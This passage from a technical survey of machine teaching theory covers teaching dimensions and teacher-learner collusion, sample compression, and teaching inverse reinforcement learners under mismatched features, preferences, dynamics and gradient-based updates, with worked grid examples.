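| Both items | It takes the apple |

No two rewards clash. For example, an agent that values neither item and one that values only the book would both leave the apple, but only the second would take the book. The lessons also pass the Goldman–Mathias test, because the only demonstration anyone can add is one in the other room, and that would identify the reward.

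A preference order cannot produce these lessons because the learner's preferences form a cycle. When the learner sees the agent take the apple, it chooses "both" over "only the apple". In the other cases, it chooses "only the apple" over "neither", "neither" over "only the book", and "only the book" over "both".

With m rooms and m items, a teacher can pair up the rooms and convey all m preferences with m/2 demonstrations, rounded up. Preference-based teaching needs m demonstrations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that both numbers are exact.

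### Why no passing lesson can be shorter

Suppose a teacher and learner pass the test, but the lessons for h and h′ clash. Then every example in the two lessons combined is true of both hypotheses. Because this combined set contains both lessons, the learner must answer both h and h′. This is impossible, so lessons that pass the test never clash.

Conversely, any set of lessons without clashes has a learner that passes the test. Given some examples, this learner looks for a hypothesis that fits them all and whose lesson is contained in them. There can't be two such hypotheses, because they would clash. The NCTD is therefore the smallest worst-case number of examples, over all targets, that any teacher and learner can achieve while passing the test.

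Preference-based lessons never clash either. If two hypotheses were each consistent with the other's lesson, the learner would have to prefer each to the other. The definitions are therefore ordered:

NCTD ≤ PBTD ≤ RTD ≤ TD

The learner in the proof needs a codebook, a complete list of lessons for every hypothesis, before teaching begins. The test places only one restriction on this codebook. For instance, suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and 1,024 items, and item i is positive under hypothesis i. For each pair of hypotheses i and j, a coin toss decides whether item i is positive under j or item j is positive under i, but never both. The lesson for hypothesis i is that item i is positive. No two hypotheses clash, so one example is always enough.

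That example rules out only about half of the wrong hypotheses, and the learner uses the codebook to rule out the others. By a rough count, most hypotheses in such a class would need six examples under the original definition and still five under the recursive one. The difference grows as the class gets larger. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) credits Simon with identifying the exact gap between no-clash and recursive teaching in 2023.

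The best codebook can also be hard to find. For recursive teaching with lessons of k examples, a simple method is to find k labelled examples that fit exactly one remaining hypothesis, make them that hypothesis's lesson, remove the hypothesis, and repeat. But for no-clash teaching, Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one example per hypothesis is enough.

### Comparison with learning from random examples

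The original teaching dimension can be much larger or much smaller than the VC dimension, and learning theorists have long asked whether some reasonable definition of teaching tracks the VC dimension more closely. The table compares the definitions on three classes.

| Class | Original | Recursive and preference-based | No-clash | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set and n singletons | n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
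| All labelings of m points | m | m | m/2, rounded up | m |
| Warmuth's class | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Warmuth's class has ten hypotheses over five points arranged in a circle. Five of the hypotheses each label two neighbouring points positive, and the other five each label such a pair and the point opposite it positive. It is the smallest class in which the recursive dimension exceeds the VC dimension.

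Hu and colleagues proved in 2017 that a class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most 39.3752d² − 3.6330d, and the same bound holds for no-clash teaching. For d = 2 the bound is 150 examples, although Warmuth's class needs only three. Simon and Zilles conjectured in 2015 that the recursive teaching dimension grows at most in proportion to d. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) added another family of classes that fits the conjecture.

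No-clash teaching may satisfy a stronger bound, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class in which its dimension exceeds the VC dimension. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) claims to prove that no such finite class exists, but its argument has a gap. The method removes hypotheses in rounds, identifying each by d labels that fit no other remaining hypothesis. This would give a recursive order with lessons of size d, so it would also prove that the recursive dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. Warmuth's class is a counterexample, because no two labels there fit exactly one hypothesis and so the method can't remove even one.

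The bound could still be true. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) describe the question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, but they settle it for one family, in which each hypothesis consists of a point in a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) and all its neighbours. They show that two examples are always enough for this family, improving on the bound of five from *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2026). Even in this family, deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard.

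### Sample compression

Sample compression is a closely related problem. A sender receives a labelled sample and keeps only a few of its examples. A receiver must recover the label of every example in the sample from those few. If the hypotheses are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, four examples are enough: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points. The receiver draws the smallest rectangle around them.

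If the sample contains every item, the sender is in effect a teacher. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that the best compression can then require collusion. For all 32 labelings of five points, two examples are enough for compression, but any lesson that passes the Goldman–Mathias test needs three. The sender can manage with two because the receiver only has to decode the examples the sender kept, and doesn't have to give the same answer if it also gets others.

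Compression can also be much harder than teaching. In Goldman and Kearns's class where every hypothesis has a private item, the teacher only needs to show that item. But the sender must be able to compress any sample, including those that lack it.

Since the 1980s, learning theorists have asked how far any sample from a class of VC dimension d can be compressed. Until 2026 the best general bound was exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reduced it to the order of d² log² d examples plus a short string of bits in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. A system of AI agents found the proof autonomously. In the scheme, sender and receiver agree on an arbitrary order of the hypotheses. The receiver groups the hypotheses that label the sender's chosen points identically and takes the first from each group. A small number of labelled examples then determine the weight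 of each chosen hypothesis in a vote.

For most of the points in this scheme, only the sender's choice of them conveys information, so the receiver doesn't need their labels. Cai and colleagues point out that choosing the first hypothesis in a group resembles recursive and no-clash teaching. However, a recursive teacher fits the order to the class and may use any item, while the sender can use only the items in the sample. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number of examples proportional to d is enough, and this remains open according to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026).

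### Learners who take the order into account

The Goldman–Mathias test treats a lesson as a set, so it ignores the order of the examples. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) also covers learners who receive one example at a time. Such a learner's preferences can depend on its current hypothesis and the hypotheses still in its version space. For example, it might always move to the nearest hypothesis that fits. The paper's framework includes the recursive, preference-based and no-clash definitions as special cases. For some sequential learners, the paper proves a bound on the number of examples that is linear in the VC dimension, whereas the general bound for unordered lessons is quadratic.

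Teacher and learner can also use the order of demonstrations to pass a code. A sequential learner can use the starting-state code and still pass the obvious version of the test, which requires that further correct examples not move the learner away from the target once it has reached it. The learner reads the code from the first demonstration and keeps its answer for as long as that answer fits. On the grid, it would answer −20 if the bottom left demonstration came first and −2 if the bottom middle one did, and later correct demonstrations would never change its answer.

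### Where cooperation ends and coding begins

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* reports that there is no generally accepted definition of collusion. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) mentions that in teaching theory the term can apply to any learner who expects to be taught. This would include a child who assumes that a parent is trying to help.

A better test for a secret code is whether teacher and learner need to agree on anything beyond what the examples mean literally. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) models teachers and learners who reason about each other without agreeing on a code beforehand. They start from a shared table of how well each set of examples fits each hypothesis. The learner works out what each set suggests, the teacher favours the sets that suggest the target most strongly, and the learner takes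 this into account. They repeat the process until nothing changes.

Suppose there are two kinds of ground, at most one of which is harmful. The teacher can show a detour around the harmful one or show nothing. At first, a learner who is shown nothing considers all three possibilities equally likely, so "all the ground is safe" has a probability of 1/3. But a teacher who knew that some ground was harmful would usually have shown the detour. Taking this into account raises the probability to 2/3, and further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 7/9, then 5/6, and eventually toward 1. Recursive teaching relied on the same preference for the singletons, but here teacher and learner come to treat silence as meaning "all the ground is safe" by reasoning alone.

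The same procedure achieves nothing with the apple and the book if the teacher gives one demonstration. Each of the four possible demonstrations fits two rewards, and each reward fits two demonstrations. Nothing favours one reading over another, so the learner is right half the time, however many rounds the two go through. To do better, they must agree on a table like the one above, and a second table works equally well:

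| The agent values | The teacher shows |
|---|---|
| Neither item | It leaves the book |
| Only the apple | It takes the apple |
| Only the book | It leaves the apple |
| Both items | It takes the book |

If the teacher uses one table and the learner uses the other, the learner gets all four rewards wrong. So the no-clash lessons for this task are a code that the two must agree on beforehand, even though the lessons pass the test. The NCTD is best read as a limit on what a teacher and learner could achieve with a prior agreement, and a pair without one can't expect to reach it.

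### A reward learner that expects informative demonstrations

Computational learning theory had studied learners who know they are being taught, but not for sequential tasks. For rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modelled teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Brown and Niekum built the expectation of a good teacher into Bayesian IRL and called the result Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It looks for rewards under which the demonstrations seem both optimal and well chosen. Its likelihood for a set of demonstrations D under a reward R is

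P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) · Π P(a | s, R)

The product multiplies the usual Boltzmann probabilities of the demonstrated state-action pairs. The new factor penalises rewards for which a good teacher would have given either a more informative or a less informative lesson. λ represents the learner's confidence that the teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative. At λ = 0, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

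To compute infoGap for a candidate reward R, the learner takes four steps:

1. Find the optimal policy under R and the half-space constraints that define its behavioural equivalence class.
2. Run SCOT, the greedy set-cover algorithm, to find the lesson that a teacher with reward R would give. Keep only as many of its demonstrations as the learner actually received.
3. Score both sets of demonstrations by how closely their constraints match those of the class. A pair of constraints scores 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions, and the score falls evenly with the angle in between.
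4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the effect with a short chain of orange, white and black states, where the agent has two actions in each state and the learner sees one demonstration. Several policies are consistent with that demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to the rewards behind all of them. BIO-IRL favours rewards that make orange and black equally good and both better than white. If black were the best colour, a good teacher would have started the demonstration at the far left and let the agent walk all the way to the right.

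In a larger test, a robot has to move a ball from one of 36 positions on a table into one of four bins at the corners. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for the table. SCOT chose demonstrations for each of 50 random rewards, and the two learners received them one at a time. BIO-IRL had fewer wrong actions and lower policy loss than ordinary Bayesian IRL.

This was the most favourable test possible for BIO-IRL, because the demonstrations came from the algorithm the learner assumed the teacher was using. A teacher who chooses demonstrations differently could mislead the learner, particularly if λ is large.

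### An exercise: applying the Goldman–Mathias test to BIO-IRL

Brown and Niekum did not apply the test to BIO-IRL. The following worked exercise uses the six-cell grid and their formulas, with redundant constraints removed. The two candidate rewards have grey weights of −2 and −20. The learner's prior makes −20 twice as likely as −2. The learner uses λ = 100, the value from the ball-sorting test, and outputs the most probable reward.

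The teacher's weight is −2, and the lesson is one demonstration from the bottom middle cell, where the agent goes left and then up. Both rewards make this optimal. Had the weight been −20, however, a good teacher would have started in the top right corner, because that demonstration conveys the whole equivalence class. At −2, no single demonstration does so, and the one from the bottom middle cell is as good a first choice as any. (SCOT has a tie to break here, and the exercise assumes that it starts in the bottom row.)

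Now someone adds a correct demonstration from the bottom left cell, where the agent steps up to the goal.

| Demonstrations | infoGap at −2 | infoGap at −20 | Odds after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle | 0 | 0.065 | 340 to 1 for −2 |
| Bottom middle and bottom left | 0.060 | 0.065 | 1.1 to 1 for −20 |

The added demonstration provides no new constraint, but it changes the learner's answer from −2 to −20, so BIO-IRL fails the test in this example. It fails because infoGap depends on the number of demonstrations. A good teacher with two demonstrations to give, and whose weight was −2, would have included one from the top right corner, where the agent crosses the grey cell. Because that demonstration is missing, the learner infers −20 instead.

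BIO-IRL's inference is sound if the same teacher chose both demonstrations, but mistaken if the second arose by accident. It uses no prearranged code in either case, so the test can reject reasonable cooperation. The test can also accept an arbitrary code, like the one for the apple and the book.

The two lessons don't clash, because the lesson for −20, the walk around the grey cell from the top right corner, is not optimal at −2. A learner with a fixed preference for −2 over −20 could therefore use the same lessons and pass.

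Lowering λ also removes the problem, but it restricts how the teacher can teach −2. At λ = 1, the bottom middle demonstration shifts the odds by only 7%, so the learner infers −20 both before and after the addition. To teach −2, the teacher has to start in the top right corner and let the agent cross the grey cell, which rules out −20 by itself.

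## When the learner sees or values the world differently from the teacher

Most of the lessons so far assume that the learner describes the world as the teacher does, with the same features, transition probabilities and discount factor, and that it has no aims of its own. A self-driving car that learns from a human driver may meet none of these conditions. It has distance sensors instead of eyes, it brakes differently, and it may follow safety rules that the driver ignores.

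### Features the learner cannot see

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that sees only part of what the reward depends on. If φ(s) is the teacher's list of features for a state, the learner sees Aφ(s), where the matrix A is the learner's "worldview". A may drop some features or merge several into one. Like Abbeel and Ng's learner, this one looks for a policy whose feature counts match the demonstrated ones. Matching feature counts is safe if A loses no information, because policies with the same feature counts earn the same return. Otherwise, two policies can look identical to the learner but earn very different returns.

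Teaching risk measures how much of the reward lies where the learner cannot see. The learner is blind to a direction v in feature space if Av = 0. With the true weights w* scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk is the length of the part of w* that lies in directions the learner cannot see. It ranges from 0, where the reward depends only on what the learner sees, to 1, where the reward depends on nothing the learner sees.

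Suppose the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T to within ε, in the features the learner sees. To bound the loss, we split the difference between their true feature counts into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, where σ is the shortest length to which A maps a unit vector perpendicular to the blind directions. The invisible part is no longer than diam, the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and each unit of it changes the return by at most ρ. Therefore

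|w*·(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ + ρ·diam

The six-cell grid shows how tight the bound is. The weights are again −1 for white and −20 for grey, with γ = 0.9, and every journey starts in the top right corner. The teacher walks around the grey cell. Each row below gives the worst a learner can do while perfectly matching this demonstration in the features it sees. The last column multiplies the bound by the length of the weight vector, about 20.02, to undo the scaling.

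| The learner sees | Teaching risk | Worst behaviour that still matches | Loss | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only grey | 0.05 | Stays on white forever | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| Cells, but not their colour | 0.67 | Enters the grey cell, waits there for two steps, then goes to the goal | 46.3 | 171 |
| Only white | 0.999 | Waits in the corner for four steps, then stays on the grey cell forever | 118.1 | 254.6 |

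The limit is two to four times the worst loss, because the diameter also has to allow for a teacher who stays on white forever and a learner who stays on grey forever. In simulations on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues found the bound conservative too. Learners with a high teaching risk often did well, though their results varied more. They did better when the discount factor was close to 1, because they then only needed to find one good area, however far away.

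When the teaching risk is high, optimal behaviour may not be the safest demonstration. Haug and colleagues use the example of a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell, so the teaching risk is 1. An optimal teacher heads for the right end and goes back and forth there, but the learner can match what it sees equally well by doing the same at the left end. At γ = 0.9, it earns either 6.2 or −6.2 on average. If the teacher instead goes back and forth between the middle cell and its right neighbour, the learner earns either 2.1 or −2.1. This improves the worst case, but a learner who picks a side at random averages zero after either demonstration.

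A learner can sometimes notice that it is missing a feature. If it cannot tell the colours of the six-cell grid apart, it has a single weight w for every cell. The teacher took the longer route, which implies that w ≥ 0, and did not linger, which implies that w ≤ 0. Only the zero reward satisfies both constraints, so the teacher must care about something other than the number of steps.

Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal under every nontrivial reward the learner can express. But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, and in a finite environment that set has corners. The learner that sees only grey is a counterexample. Its risk is 0.05, yet the detour is optimal under any negative weight on grey, so the learner has no evidence that white matters too.

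### Teaching features as well as behaviour

If demonstrations can't convey what the learner doesn't see, the teacher can extend what it sees. For a robot this could mean an extra sensor, and for a person, advice about what to watch. Haug and colleagues assume a fixed list of teachable features. Without that restriction the teacher could teach w* itself as a single feature, which would amount to stating the reward. Their algorithm, TRGreedy, repeats three steps:

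1. For each teachable feature, calculate what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. Teach the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. Demonstrate the task, and let the learner train a policy that matches the demonstration in its extended set of features.

On the six-cell grid, teaching "grey" to the colour-blind learner lowers its risk from 0.67 to 0, because the learner can then subtract the grey count from the total to get the white count.

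In 100 experiments with 70 randomly generated teachable features, TRGreedy did much better than teaching features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with every candidate feature and picks the one with the best result, but that method is far slower and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. With TRGreedy, the teacher needs to know only the reward and the learner's blind directions, though knowing the blind directions is still a demanding requirement.

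A shared view of the task also helps people learn. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had machines teach 480 people to label items on a grid. When a teacher arranged the items much as the students did, it could get 40% of the labels wrong and students still did about as well as with an error-free teacher whose arrangement was very different.

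### Learners with preferences of their own

A learner may see every feature and still be unable or unwilling to copy the teacher. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that teaches a vegetarian to cook by demonstrating roast chicken.

Their main example is a grid where collecting a star earns 1 and collecting a plus earns 0.9. As a simplified version, suppose the agent's star and plus counts can add up to at most 10. The teacher's best policy collects only stars, so its feature counts are (10, 0). The learner dislikes something next to the stars and will spend at most a tenth of its time there, which limits its star count to 1. Of the feature counts it will accept, it picks those closest to the teacher's, which are (1, 0) and earn 1. It could have earned 9.1 with (1, 9), but each plus would have moved its counts further from the teacher's.

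A teacher who knows the constraint can demonstrate (1, 9), which the learner will match exactly. In general, the teacher looks for the policy with the highest reward among those the learner will accept. If the constraints are linear, finding it is a linear program. The gain from taking the constraints into account is the reward of that policy minus the reward of the acceptable policy closest to the teacher's optimum. This gain can't be negative, and in this example it is 8.1.

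The problem is harder if the learner treats its preferences as costs to weigh against a good match. The teacher then has to solve a problem with two levels:

choose π_T to maximise R(π_L), where π_L is the learner's own best response to π_T

This has the same structure as Zhu's general machine teaching problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues replace the inner problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single optimisation problem. That problem is not convex, and a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so they run the search from two starting points and keep the better result.

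The experiment used ten random 10-by-10 grids with stars, pluses and dots worth 0.2. A learner with no preferences earned 8.0 from either kind of teacher. A learner that avoided certain cells near the stars earned 0.01 when the teacher ignored this and 7.20 when the teacher allowed for it. The second result is 10% below 8.0, about what the learner must lose by collecting pluses instead of stars. The learner with the most restrictions earned 0.00 when the teacher ignored its preferences and 1.30 when the teacher allowed for them. A preference reduces the reward only if it conflicts with the teacher's best policy, and the differences here are large partly because the experiment always put what these learners disliked close to the most valuable objects.

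Adapting the lesson to the learner can also misrepresent the reward. A learner that sees nine pluses collected for every star, and doesn't know the teacher was adapting to its aversion, may conclude that pluses are worth more than stars. If it later loses the aversion, it will keep collecting pluses and earn 9 when it could earn 10.

A teacher who doesn't know the constraints can infer them from the learner's responses. In the first of two methods that Tschiatschek and colleagues propose, the teacher starts with the optimal policy. If the learner responds to (10, 0) with (1, 0), its star count can't go above 1, because otherwise it would have come closer. This inference requires the set of acceptable feature counts to be convex. The best remaining target is (1, 9), which the learner matches, so teaching ends after two lessons. When the learner matches a lesson to within ε, its reward is within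 ε of the best it could accept. But with m linear constraints and d reward features, the number of lessons can grow as fast as mᵈ.

In the second method, the teacher aims slightly beyond the learner's latest feature counts, in the direction of w*. The learner's reward then rises in every round if a policy with the required feature counts exists. In simulations, both methods soon did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start. They also did better than a cautious teacher who assumed every possible constraint.

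### One lesson for a class of different learners

The third mismatch concerns how the world works. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) examines whether one demonstration can serve several learners that differ in this way, and *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) extends the analysis.

In their example, an agent can go straight to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step or head for a junction that leads to a place giving 2 per step. The first learner always reaches the junction, while the second reaches it with probability p on each attempt and otherwise stays where it is. If p is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 at γ = 0.9, the second learner should keep trying. Both learners then have the same optimal policy, and the same demonstrations can teach both. If p is lower, the second learner should go straight to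 the place with reward 1. Demonstrating either choice then misleads one of the learners, and if the teacher demonstrates neither, both learners are left with no comparison between the two places.

Different discount factors cause the same difficulty. A learner with γ = 0.9 should go to the farther place, which has a reward of 2, while one with γ = 0.01 should go to the nearer place. If the teacher demonstrates going to the farther place, the learner with γ = 0.01 will conclude that the reward there is at least 100 times the reward at the nearer place, assuming the junction has no reward.

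One demonstration can teach two learners the target reward even when that reward gives them different optimal policies. Suppose two learners differ only in their controls at one junction, where "left" takes the first learner to a star and the second to a plus, and "right" does the opposite. If a demonstration elsewhere shows that the star is better, each learner can work out its own way to the star, although their optimal policies differ at the junction. This contradicts Lopes and Melo (2019), who state that one demonstration can teach both learners if and only if the target reward gives them the same optimal policy. It also contradicts the weaker claim in Melo and Lopes (2021) that a shared optimal policy is necessary.

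Agents with different controls need different policies under the same reward. Melo and Lopes nevertheless present a very similar pair of agents as a negative result, because one demonstration leads the two to different policies. One demonstration fails when the only states that reveal the missing information are those where the learners should act differently, as in the example with the unreliable move. It is sure to work if the learners share an optimal policy without ties, can all represent the reward, and see the best action in every state.

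If one lesson isn't enough, the teacher can split it. Melo and Lopes's SplitTeach algorithm computes a lesson for each learner, shows the whole class the examples that all the lessons share, and gives each learner the rest separately. JointTeach instead looks for the single lesson with the smallest total loss across the class. Melo and Lopes tested both on a model of brushing teeth in which one of two learners can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. Separate lessons needed examples equal to 50% of the number of states and SplitTeach needed 40%, both without any loss. JointTeach needed 30%, with an average loss of 2.2. Teaching both learners as if they were the first also took 30% but had a loss of 3.9, and teaching both as if they were the second had a loss of 17.0.

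Differences between learners are less of an obstacle in classification. One teaching set in Goldman and Kearns's sense works for all version-space learners with the same hypotheses, whatever they believed beforehand. Learners that follow different fixed rules are harder to teach together, but more examples can make up for the difference. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) shows this for ridge regression and for estimating an average.

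Two ridge regression learners with regularisation strengths of 1 and 2 cannot both learn a target weight of 1 exactly from the same finite lesson. With inputs no larger than 1, 49 examples bring both to within 0.01 of the target, by Zhu and colleagues' formula. If the strengths are 1 and 3, it takes 98. A class with every strength between 1 and 2 still needs only 49 examples, because only the smallest and largest strengths matter. Dividing that class into 21 groups and teaching each group with its own single example lowers the total to 21.

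More examples work here because each one contains the answer, and enough of them outweigh any regulariser. A demonstration, however, gives only indirect information about the reward, because the learner interprets it through its own model of the world. If two learners draw opposite conclusions from a demonstration, repeating it doesn't help.

### What a wrong model of the learner costs

A teacher rarely knows the learner's dynamics, discount factor or learning rule exactly. How much a small error matters depends on which of these the teacher gets wrong and how the learner uses the reward.

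Small differences in dynamics can be harmless if the learner only has to act in its own environment. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that tries to visit each state as often as the expert does. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment, it loses at most

γ·R_max·d / (1 − γ)²

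where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. For each state and action, add up the differences between the two environments' transition probabilities; d is the largest such sum. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a move that always works for the expert fails for the learner once in a hundred times. Then d = 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a better proof would not improve it in general. They also propose a learner that prepares for the worst dynamics within a set range, and its performance was more stable in their experiments.

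Errors in the learner's assumptions affect the inferred reward much more than the behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that with almost any model of the demonstrator, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The paper suggests that the policies would presumably still be similar if the error was small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure that distinguishes small errors from large ones, and find that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the reward. In their longer analysis of the same year, they conclude that none of the three standard models of the demonstrator is robust to even slight errors in the discount factor or transition function.

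Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner can't distinguish a reward R from R + 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s), however large the potentials Φ are. At the true discount factor, the added term would have to be 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to be neutral, so it is too small by 0.01Φ(s′). A potential of 10,000 in one state therefore acts as a penalty of 100 each time the agent enters that state.

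This is consistent with the result for dynamics. A learner that infers and plans with the same wrong model can still reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, because the two errors cancel. The damage appears when someone uses the inferred reward with the correct model or in a new environment. Restricting the features also helps to limit the effect of a wrong model. On the six-cell grid, where the reward depends only on colour, the same error in the discount factor shifts the point of indifference for grey slightly, from −2.539 to −2.497. A learner would exclude the true weight only if that weight lay between these two numbers.

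In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) examine which errors about the learner a teacher can make and still teach classification effectively. Their learner gives each hypothesis a score and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis.

- Errors about the learner's initial scores do limited harm. If every estimate is within 20% of the true score, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended.
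- Errors about the features do limited harm if small changes to an example rarely change its label. But the guarantee weakens as η approaches 1 and disappears at η = 1, which is the strict version-space learner that most teaching theory assumes.
- Errors about the learning rate have no such limit. However small the error is, in some tasks the learner is still wrong at least half the time after the lesson, and in others the lesson is far longer than necessary.

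In the third case, for example, a teacher who believes that η = 0.9 expects three contradicting examples to cut a wrong hypothesis to a thousandth of its initial score. If η is really 0.5, the hypothesis keeps an eighth of its score after three examples and falls below a thousandth only after ten. In tests on telling moths from butterflies, Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time seemed to cause most of the failures. They suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress and stop only when the learner has reached the target.

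## Teaching step by step in response to the learner

A teacher that checks the learner's progress can also choose the next example based on that progress. Most of the lessons so far were sets of examples that the teacher computed in advance and could present in any order. That suits a version-space learner, which gains nothing from seeing an example twice. But many learning algorithms adjust their weights a little after each example, so the order matters and a repeated example can still teach something. Their teacher can plan the whole sequence in advance or choose each example after seeing how the learner responded to the last one.

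### The next best example for a gradient learner

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a learner that uses stochastic gradient descent. After each example it computes the gradient g of its loss on that example and takes a step in the opposite direction, w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg, where η is the learning rate. If the target is w*, the squared distance to it after the step is

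‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(w_t − w*)·g

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² an example's difficulty and (w_t − w*)·g its usefulness, where g is the gradient of the learner's loss on that example. Difficulty depends only on the learner's current weights w_t and is large when the learner's prediction is badly wrong, while usefulness also depends on the target weights w* and is large when the step leads toward them. Their "omniscient" teacher knows the learner's weights, loss and learning rate η, and picks the example that minimises η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness.

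Suppose the learner is at (0, 0), the target is (3, 4), η = 0.5, the loss is half the squared error, and all labels are true. The squared distance to the target is 25.

| Example x | Difficulty | Usefulness | Squared distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 9 | 18.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| (0.85, 1.13) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 400 | 100 | 25 |

The last three examples move the learner straight toward the target and differ only in how far they move it. The third example moves it exactly to the target. The fourth is twice as useful as the third but four times as difficult, and it moves the learner past the target to (6, 8), as far from the target as it was before the step.

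If the teacher can only use examples of length 1, the best choice halves the learner's distance to the target each time, and thirteen examples bring the learner to within 0.001 of it. In general, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the target grows only with log(1/ε) if the teacher can always construct an example that closes at least a fixed share of the remaining gap without overshooting. Liu and colleagues prove that this is possible for squared, logistic and SVM losses. A teacher with a fixed pool of items can match this rate if it may combine them and they span the direction from the learner's starting point to the target. If it can only rescale single items, the pool must contain a suitable direction for whatever error remains.

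This rate is often called exponential convergence. A learner given random examples also converges exponentially when the labels are free of error, but more slowly. With 100 features, η = 0.5 and examples of length 1, the best examples reduce the distance a thousandfold in 10 steps, while random ones take about 1,800. The ratio between these step counts depends on the number of features, not on the precision required. The advantage over random examples becomes exponential when their labels are noisy, because the learner must then shrink its learning rate to average out the noise.

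The trade-off between the two terms produces a curriculum. At the start the gradients are large and overshooting is the main danger, so the teacher chooses easy examples. Near the target the gradients are small and the usefulness term dominates, so the teacher chooses harder ones. Liu and colleagues saw this shift when their teacher chose images of handwritten digits. A learner given the same examples in random order converged more slowly, so part of the benefit came from the order.

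A teacher who can't see the learner's weights can ask it questions instead. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) counts these questions along with the teaching examples and finds that the total usually still grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The exception is when the learner's answers don't determine its exact output and the teacher can only rescale items from a pool.

### Reward learners that take small steps

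Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule to demonstrations. Their learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, in which an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the Q-values allow for the agent's own randomness later on. After a demonstration ξ from state s, the learner updates its reward weights by

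w_{t+1} = w_t + η(μ(ξ) − μ_t(s))

Here μ(ξ) is the vector of feature counts along the demonstration, and μ_t(s) is the vector of counts the learner expects from its own behaviour starting in s. The learner raises the weights of features that the teacher collected more of than the learner would have, and lowers the others. The gradient is μ_t(s) − μ(ξ), so an omniscient teacher can substitute it into Liu and colleagues' formula and pick the starting state and trajectory that bring the weights closest to w*.

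The six-cell grid shows one such step. The teacher's weights are −1 for white and −20 for grey, and the learner starts with −1 for both. For simplicity, the learner considers only two routes from each start, one through the grey cell and one around it. From the top right corner, it would cross the grey cell 80% of the time. The teacher demonstrates the detour, and with η = 1 the learner's weights move to 0.83 for white and −1.72 for grey. The learner then crosses the grey cell only 3% of the time. The positive weight for white is harmless only because this learner cannot linger. A demonstration from the bottom middle cell would have left the weights farther from the target, and one from the bottom left would not have changed them.

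A second demonstration from the top right corner would now move the learner's weights by less than 0.1, although they are still more than 18 away from the teacher's. The update depends on the difference between the learner's behaviour and the teacher's, and hardly any difference is left.

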